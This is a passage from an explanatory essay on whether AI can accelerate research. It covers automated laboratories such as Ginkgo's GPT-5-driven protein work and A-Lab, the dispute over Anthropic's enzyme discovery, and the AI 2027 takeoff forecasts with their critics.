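The software feedback loop can continue while new fabs are being built. If software efficiency kept doubling every six months, the rate Eth and Davidson chose for recent progress, it would double five times in the two and a half years it takes to build a fab, and the chips in use at the start could do 32 times as much work. Over four years, long enough to bring the fab close to full output, the gain would be 256-fold. By comparison, moving from N2 to A14 takes up to three years and gives at most about 1.4 times as much computing per unit of power.

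This calculation assumes that researchers can keep finding improvements without more experiment compute, which is the main uncertainty about the software loop. But even if nobody built another fab, the stock of chips would keep growing because existing fabs would still produce them. Suppose companies have 100 chips and the fabs make 50 more each year. If no chips wear out, the stock would grow to 150, 200 and 250 over three years. Growth would slow from 50% to 25% a year, but the number of possible experiments would still rise.

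Companies can also use existing fabs differently. In the second quarter of 2026, 66% of TSMC's revenue came from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, and 22% came from smartphones. If revenue is a fair guide to capacity, moving all smartphone production to high-performance computing would increase high-performance computing production by a third. Phone companies would resist, and the supply of packaging and memory would have to grow too. TSMC is already making a smaller change by converting some 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre production.

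AI companies could increase experiment compute even faster by taking chips away from customers. A company that uses 60% of its chips for research and 40% to serve customers could raise its research compute by a third within days by moving half of its customer-serving chips to research. It would lose revenue that could pay for future chips, so it would do this only if it expected large gains from the research. It could make the move only once or twice before running out of chips to shift.

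## Laboratory experiments in biology and materials

In the software loop, AI companies can improve algorithms without a chemistry or biology laboratory. The chip-technology loop has to wait for laboratory work because new chip materials need physical trials, such as the test wafers TSMC makes for each new process. Most of the medical and industrial benefits people hope for from better AI also need laboratory work. They depend on what Cunningham and colleagues call broad capabilities, as opposed to capabilities that feed back into AI research.

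Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of AI's recent discoveries have been in fields where results can be checked fairly quickly, such as mathematics. Automated laboratories, where robots run experiments designed by software, are meant to speed up checking in the life sciences.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria to obtain a lysate, a liquid containing the machinery that cells use to build proteins. They then add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, energy sources and chemical building blocks. The ingredients affect one another, so a cheap recipe is hard to find by reasoning alone.

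In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, and a program rejected designs the robots could not carry out. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. The robots combined the ingredients, usually left them to react for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the test protein glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

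The six rounds used 480 plates and nearly 30,000 mixtures. The whole project used more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 got a unit conversion wrong and filled the wells with only two sugars.

The best recipe made a gram of protein for $422, 40% less than the previous record of $698. A litre of the new mixture cost about 23% less and contained 27% more protein. Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, which made up more than 90% of the cost of the old recipe. But the laboratory's standard protocol set those two amounts, so that part of the saving was not due to GPT-5.

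The higher yield also has several possible causes. Before the fourth round, GPT-5 received internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Ginkgo's staff introduced a better lysate and a new DNA template at about the same time. Results improved sharply, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The figures for the old recipe come from another laboratory's paper, so differences in lysate quality may explain some of the improvement over it. GPT-5 did contribute useful ideas, though. Before it saw the paper describing the previous record, it had suggested several of the cheap ingredients used to set that record.

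OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, only six showed up on a standard laboratory test. The authors all work or have worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo. According to Ginkgo's press release on ManufacturingTomorrow, the paper had not been peer reviewed when they released it.

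### What set the pace

People still did much of the work. They wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the lysate, loaded and unloaded supplies, and adjusted ingredients that the robots could not dispense accurately. They also bought ingredients from a list GPT-5 generated, though most of the enzymes on it were not for sale.

Six 20-hour reactions run one after another take five days, but the project took six months. Smith and colleagues don't say where the rest of the time went. The first three rounds used 242 plates in about four months, and the last three used 238 in two months. Reactions took equally long in both halves, so they can't explain the difference. Preparing materials, fixing the procedure and getting plates through the machines probably limited the speed.

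When the laboratory was busy with other work, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Others took only six hours because a machine was available to shake them. So even the reaction time depended partly on equipment.

### A-Lab and newer materials laboratories

A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders of the kind used in batteries and ceramics. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Computer models had predicted that the targets would be stable, and the team described the 41 as new.

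A-Lab's robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. The pattern of scattered X-rays indicates which crystals a sample contains. Software trained on published recipes proposed the first recipes to try, which produced 35 of the 41 compounds. When a recipe failed, another algorithm used the results to suggest different ones, which produced the other six.

The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues argued in 2024 that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that the software had interpreted the X-ray patterns poorly. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements are mixed at random across certain positions, rather than arranged in the predicted regular order. Ceder accepted that people could analyse the patterns more carefully, but defended the work as a demonstration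 of what an automated laboratory can do.

This criticism does not apply to A-Lab's speed at making samples. But if an expert needed half a day to check each of the 41 results, checking would take about 20 working days, longer than A-Lab took to make the samples. Ginkgo's robots had an easier task, because their results could be scored fairly directly by the brightness of a known protein.

Newer laboratories try to get more information from each experiment. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a system that continuously varies a chemical mixture as it flows through a narrow channel. The system takes a measurement every half second instead of waiting for each reaction to settle, and collects at least ten times as much data as the group's earlier method. This works for reactions that sensors can follow in a moving liquid, but not for powders that need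 hours in a furnace.

Investors also expect a lot from automated materials research. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, raised $300 million in 2025 to look for materials such as better superconductors. Google DeepMind announced an automated materials laboratory in Britain later that year. Neither announcement is evidence that discovery has become faster.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

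AI can sometimes make a discovery in a day by using data that took laboratories years to produce. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) announced one such result. The enzyme, found in viruses that infect bacteria, is a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene is next to a long series of repeated DNA sequences that resemble the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

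*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude searched databases of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They narrowed more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases to 20 promising candidates, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. One agent noticed the tandem repeats while reading the raw DNA, although its instructions had not mentioned them. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis.

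Researchers had already done much of the necessary laboratory work. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) traces the enzyme to a virus isolated from American pig farms. The researchers who isolated it published its genome in 2021, identified the enzyme and suggested that it had an associated RNA. Other laboratories studied related viruses in 2022 and 2023. SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* adds that Anthropic used earlier measurements of an infected cell to show that the repeats are active. Fifteen minutes after infection, RNA copied from the repeats made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA.

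Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same experimental data as Claude. He had also uploaded unpublished drafts of his work to Claude and worried that Anthropic had used them for training. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

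Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Mestre as calling it "essentially the same finding." Claude could still have reached the finding independently. In a test that Infobae describes, the four most capable of seven Claude models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt. These models can therefore see the pattern easily, but the test doesn't rule out that earlier training helped. Either way, Claude could not have found the system without the viruses that other people had collected and sequenced.

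Yoon and colleagues write that such sequence databases double in size every four years, which is about 19% a year. Faster searching can clear the backlog of unexamined data, which may be large. Once AI systems have worked through it, the rate of such discoveries will depend more on how fast laboratories add new sequences.

Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does, and Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active. Its human scientists do all of the project's laboratory work. The next step can take decades, as it did with CRISPR. Japanese researchers noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, but scientists did not show until 2012 that they could program it to cut chosen pieces of DNA.

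### Why experiments take time

Laboratory research can be slow because there are too few people or machines, because researchers try the wrong things, or because the processes under study take time. Automation affects each kind of delay differently.

| Cause of delay | Example | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Handling and queues | Ginkgo's plates waiting in a busy laboratory | more robots, instruments and supplies |
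| Experiments that lead nowhere | A-Lab's failed first recipes | better predictions and choice of experiments |
| Growth, reaction or disease | a tumour returning years after treatment | a different experiment or an earlier sign of the outcome |

More robots could have removed much of the delay in Ginkgo's project, but they would do little to speed up a study of ageing in mice, because the researchers mostly wait for the mice to get old.

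Choosing better experiments reduces the number of rounds, but this requires good predictions. In the first three rounds at Ginkgo, another language model acted as a senior scientist and graded GPT-5's designs. Some high-graded and some low-graded designs produced the best mixtures, so the grades did not clearly predict what would work.

The times that biology sets vary enormously:

| Work | Typical time |
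|---|---|
| Growing a bacterial culture | overnight |
| Experiments on human cells, which divide about once a day | days to weeks |
| Growing stem cells into mature tissue | weeks to months |
| Breeding one generation of mice | about three months |
| Testing whether a drug causes cancer in rats | two years |
| First trial of a drug in people (phase 1) | several months |
| Trial in patients with the disease (phase 2) | several months to two years |
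| Large trial to confirm the benefit (phase 3) | one to four years |

These times can sometimes be shortened. Doctors can measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood within weeks, instead of waiting to see whether they develop AIDS. But researchers first needed long studies to learn that the early measurement predicts the later outcome. For many diseases, such as Alzheimer's, researchers still lack an early measurement that reliably predicts how much a treatment will help.

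### When half the time is fixed

Suppose a project has six rounds. In each, researchers spend a month analysing data and planning, then a month waiting for cells to grow. AI then makes the analysis and planning instant.

| | Rounds | Months per round | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 2 | 12 months | 1 |
| Instant analysis | 6 | 1 | 6 months | 2 |
| Instant analysis, half as many rounds | 3 | 1 | 3 months | 4 |
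| Instant analysis, right the first time | 1 | 1 | 1 month | 12 |

Even instant analysis would, alone, only double the project's speed. To work ten times as fast, the team would have to finish in 1.2 months, which leaves time for only one round.

Robots can shorten the project further by running some of the rounds in parallel, but this requires many more experiments. Suppose each round compares ten options, and the best option depends on the choices made in earlier rounds. Six rounds in sequence take six months and need 60 experiments. To combine three rounds into one, the laboratory has to test every combination of their options, which takes 1,000 experiments. Doing this twice would finish the project in two months but need 2,000 experiments. Combining all six rounds would take a million experiments.

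### Amodei's argument

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei uses the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much an additional unit of intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He argues that extra intelligence can be of little use when experiments are slow, data are missing, a system is too chaotic to predict, or laws and physical limits get in the way.

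He expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, a highly intelligent system could find ways around many of them, for example by designing a faster experiment or learning from cells what researchers now learn from animals. In his scenario, millions of copies of an AI smarter than most Nobel Prize winners do nearly everything biologists do, not just data analysis, and direct robots and human staff where necessary.

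Amodei argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of broadly useful discoveries, such as CRISPR and cheap DNA sequencing. A few researchers make most of them, often many years after they first become possible. One of his examples is CRISPR, whose repeats were first seen 25 years before it was used as a programmable tool. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

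Amodei is very doubtful about 100 years of progress in a single year, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt. In the worked example, the speed-up is much smaller for the same reason. But that example follows one project, while Amodei is estimating the output of a whole field. A field can make ten times as many discoveries without any project getting faster if it runs more projects or a larger share of them succeed.

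Clinical trials are the hardest part of Amodei's case. He thinks they are slow largely because many drugs have small or unclear effects. Statistics partly support him, since the number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the drug's effect relative to the variation between patients. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. This was very fast for a vaccine, but testing and manufacturing still took nearly all of the eleven months, even with ample money and a disease that was spreading quickly.

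### The sceptics' replies

Part of the sceptical case comes from drug research. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over the same period, many laboratory methods became hundreds or thousands of times cheaper. Scannell later argued that the main problem is that tests on cells and animals poorly predict what happens in patients. If he is right, using AI to run the same tests faster will mostly speed up the selection of drugs that don't work in patients.

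Andreas Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano similarly calculated in 2021 that choosing drugs less likely to fail in trials is worth more than making early research faster or cheaper. Amodei could accept this, since he expects AI to make better choices. The disagreement is over whether existing data on human biology are enough for AI to learn to make those choices, or whether the missing data can only come from more trials.

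In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise the broader objection that developers learn much of what they need from using a system in the real world, and that this has to go slowly where mistakes can hurt people. Governments can change the rules that cause part of this delay, but regulators also need time to find side effects that appear only after years of use.

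Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved. If AI chose drugs so well that every one succeeded, the same number of trials would produce ten times as many approvals, which is the most that better choices alone could achieve. A success rate of 50% would produce five times as many. Each drug would also still have to go through its trials. If those take seven years, patients would wait at least that long for a new drug, however quickly AI designed it.

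## AI 2027: a dated forecast of explosive progress and its critics

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. Co-author Scott Alexander summarised the forecast in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In his summary, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. The resulting explosion takes them past human level in the middle of that year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have said that this timeline was faster than their median forecast, but close to what most of them then thought was the most likely outcome.

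### From an automated coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the arithmetic behind the last part of the scenario. It assumes that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing. The company can then use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best human coder.

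A "superhuman AI researcher" does the same for all AI research, including the choice of experiments. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher, on a logarithmic scale. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years humans alone would need with the same chips. They also assign each milestone a progress multiplier, which here applies only to software.

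| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median time with AI | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | about 4 months | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | about 4 months | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | about 2 months | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – | April 2028 |

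The median date for superintelligence is later than the date you get by adding up the three median times, because each step could take much longer than its median but not much shorter.

The step from coder to researcher, which would take four years with humans alone, would take almost ten months at a constant multiplier of 5 and about two months at 25. The simulation raises the multiplier gradually from 5 to 25 as the work gets done, increasing it by the same factor for each equal share of the work.

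| Part of the human-only work | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 5 to 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Second year | 7.5 to 11.2 | 1.3 |
| Third year | 11.2 to 16.7 | 0.9 |
| Fourth year | 16.7 to 25 | 0.6 |

The total is 4.8 months. In general, H human-only years take

H · (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

calendar years, where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and end. Kokotajlo and Lifland also see a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case this step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median to about four months, which gives July 2027.

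Humans alone would need 118 years for the three steps together. At a constant multiplier of 5, the steps would still take 24 years. The forecast of about one year therefore depends on the much higher multipliers of systems that do not yet exist.

### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They guess how much the company would gain from concentrating its chips on the best project, running smaller experiments, wasting fewer runs and designing better tests, and how much it would lose because identical agents share blind spots. Multiplying these guesses gives an overall research speedup of 5.8 times, which they lower to 5.

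For the superhuman researcher, a similar list of guesses gave a multiplier of 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and relied on two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. One method starts with an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier research and estimated that researchers who worked 30 times as fast on the same chips would make progress 7 times as fast. The other factors in this method allow for more researchers, better ones and less diversity among them.

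The forecast depends here on the disputed role of experiment compute. A sevenfold gain from 30 times faster labour corresponds to σ = 1 with a labour weight of about 0.57. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the same labour would less than double research effort. The poll cannot distinguish between these cases, because its question was about having less compute per researcher and only six people were polled.

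The 19 years for the next step come from a formula for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes 10 years' worth of research to build AI that matches the company's median researcher, and 5 more to build a superhuman researcher. That raises the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next step is twice as large, so the total has to grow by that factor twice, from 15 years' worth to about 34, an increase of 19.

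These assumptions imply an r of about 4, compared with Davidson's 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that Davidson's method gives too little weight to new abilities. It mainly measures how much less compute a modern algorithm needs to match an old result, but an old algorithm might need vastly more compute to match a modern result, or might never match it. They compare this to Magnus Carlsen, who would not match the best chess programs even after billions of years of study. The argument supports a higher r but does not show that it should be 4.

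They also answer the objection that a task AI can't speed up will hold back everything else. If AI chose experiments that were three times as valuable, progress would triple even if each one took as long to run as before. The skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them is called research taste. In a survey of eight people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the median respondent thought research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the research taste of the best employee instead of the median one. The reply works only if AI's research taste can go far beyond the human range, and the authors support that assumption by extrapolating from differences among people.

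Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80% interval for superintelligence of June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

### The curve behind the starting date

The March 2027 date for the superhuman coder came from a separate work, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). One of its methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, and one version of that method assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Critics objected that this assumption largely determines the result, regardless of the data. The table illustrates the problem, using four months for the first doubling.

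| Growth in time horizon still needed | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 40 months | 26 months |
| Million-fold | 80 months | 35 months |
| Billion-fold | 120 months | 38 months |

On the accelerating curve, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. An error of a factor of a million in the horizon AI needs to reach would move the forecast date by only a year.

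One reason to expect some acceleration is that later doublings may require fewer new skills than early ones. Someone who can manage a one-year project, for example, can probably manage a two-year one. But this doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before.

In May 2025, Lifland corrected the model in response to feedback, which moved his dates moderately later, and added an analysis of how much the accelerating curve mattered. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, made a larger correction in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon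 method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and disagreement about the curve could lead to vastly different predictions.

They therefore added methods that use AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, the model extrapolates the uplift minus 1. If AI now makes engineers twice as fast as they would be without it, three doublings of that quantity, from 1 to 8, would make them nine times as fast.

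Other forecasters had been more cautious from the start. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI 2027, 6 Months Later*. The six-month review found that only Anthropic focused strongly on coding agents for its own research, while other companies prioritized consumer products.

### How the forecast has done

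When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July 2026 they put the figure at about 75%. The superhuman coder, which the scenario predicted for March 2027, would arrive around March 2028 at the first rate and in the autumn of 2027 at the second.

The online publication Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecast did worst on AI's speed-up of work, the quantity its takeoff model depends on most. The forecasters themselves estimated that this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. Revenue at the leading companies was 80% of the prediction and later rose above it.

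Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's November report then led to a much bigger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the 1.7-fold progress multiplier implied by METR's figures to estimate that Anthropic was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The multiplier had previously been the measure furthest behind the scenario.

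All of the post's authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, a company would then rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given its arrival before 2029 only a 50% chance. Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027.

They also give a 35% to 65% chance that a stronger milestone, AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task, will be reached before 2028. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) reproduces a chart of each *AI 2027* author's date for this milestone, all between September 2027 and September 2028.

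The post uses several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research AI can do | late 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
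| Tom Davidson's toy model, if a software explosion occurs | some time in 2027 |
| Keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These results agree fairly well, but several use the same few months of data from one company. If Anthropic's acceleration was partly a single jump, or if METR attributed too much of it to AI, several of the dates would all be too early. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

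The last method also relies on rare simulations, because even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November 2026. Selecting those simulations makes sense if the model is basically sound and its settings were wrong, but if the model itself is wrong, they may match November by accident. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

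Some people who broadly share the concerns in *AI 2027* are less confident about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress soon.

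### The case for gradual progress

In a 2026 essay, Nathan Lambert, who has trained open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, predicts "lossy self-improvement". He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development but expects friction to reduce the gain in every round. He argues that AI can automate only a narrow part of research, that teams still compete for limited chips, and that extra agents working in parallel add less and less, which means a low λ in the research equation. A hundred times as many agents would speed up research 25-fold with λ = 0.7, but only fourfold with λ = 0.3.

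Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made an older version of the argument in 2011. They wrote that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need for the next advance, an effect they called the "complexity brake". Language models weaken the original argument, because developers built them without first understanding the brain. But a modern training system also has many interacting parts, and a change that helps one can harm another. If each improvement makes the next one harder to test, research can slow even when AI does more of it.

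Lambert's and Allen's arguments concern the speed of research, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion mainly concerns the economy. Companies have to find uses for a new technology, reorganise work around it and learn which mistakes it makes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign buildings laid out for steam power. AI could spread through the economy with a similar delay even if progress were explosive inside an AI company, which needs only its own staff and computers to use a new model for research. Slow adoption would affect research indirectly by limiting the revenue that pays for chips.

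Naam's evidence, which bears more directly on research, comes from figures OpenAI and Google have published on how often AI succeeds at real tasks inside the companies. He calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates of the METR time horizon based on the models' capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can handle by more than a factor of 100, and that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implied.

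Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen internal ones at a factor of only 2 or 3, and reports no sign that it is growing quickly. Different measures of human time may explain some of the disagreement. METR measures how long generally skilled programmers take, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Removing a factor of ten would leave a gap of 3 or 4. But a company deciding whether to replace specialists should use the specialist's time, so this explanation does not make Naam's short horizons less important.

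Redwood Research also finds that when results are easy and cheap to check, AI can complete programming tasks about 20 times as long as METR's test would suggest. A company that can turn more of its research into such tasks could therefore progress much faster than Naam's average suggests.

Surveys generally give later dates. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from a panel of experts and from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition, under which the AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

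The survey took place in April and May, before METR's report. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The medians also estimate only when AI will reach a certain level, not how fast it will advance afterwards, so someone who expects general AI in 2050 could still expect a sharp takeoff that year.

### A plausible explosion without a date

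Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, take a position between these two, concluding that an intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence but far from certain. The 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

Their mechanism is the software loop. They estimate that once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at today's pace could expand the research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

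They ask readers to imagine AI companies with a tenth of their present researchers. Progress would probably slow dramatically, which suggests that many more researchers could speed it up. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because adding researchers need not speed progress as much as removing them slows it. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour to a tenth divides research effort by 5.5, while increasing labour tenfold multiplies effort by only 1.8.

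The paper lists four frictions: diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. The authors think the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion, though it relies on limited data. They have only indirect evidence about hard-to-automate tasks and no direct evidence about slow processes. They also think AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general.

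Citing Cunningham and colleagues, they write that productivity gains from AI were still short of the threshold but probably approaching it. They tentatively extrapolate that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such an extrapolation depends heavily on its starting point, as a rough calculation shows. Naam reports a METR horizon of 4 hours at 80% success for a model from early 2026. If that horizon doubled every three months, it would exceed 2,000 hours, about a working year, by mid-2028. At the same rate, OpenAI's 16 minutes in October 2026 would grow to about 34 hours, less than a working week.

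### What each side expects by the end of 2027

The end of 2027 is a useful test because the positions now imply visibly different results by then. Not every author has made a prediction for that date, so some entries in the table follow from the trends described above.

| Position | What it concerns | By the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | research speed | probably a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps AI better than top experts at nearly everything |
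| thezvi | research speed | a superhuman AI researcher possible, at somewhat less than even odds |
| Chan and colleagues | research speed | no date for an explosion; on METR's tests, tasks that take people weeks or months |
| Naam | research speed | real research tasks of about 3 to 8 hours at 80% success, if they double every three to four months |
| Lambert | research speed | AI in most parts of development, but no runaway acceleration |
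| Narayanan and Kapoor | effects on the economy | slow changes in most workplaces, even if models improve quickly |
| Median expert in the June survey | date of general AI | no general AI |

Lifland and Naam both expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so the scores alone will not show who is right. They disagree about whether AI can take over the parts of research that benchmarks don't measure. If Lifland is right, an AI company should be able to stop having people choose its experiments without slowing down. Naam's view implies that the company's researchers will still have to break projects into short tasks and step in to rescue many of them. Outsiders will be able to tell only if AI companies publish more of the kind of data that Anthropic removed from METR's report. A deliberate slowdown would also make the outcome harder to interpret, because Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast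 that there won't be one.
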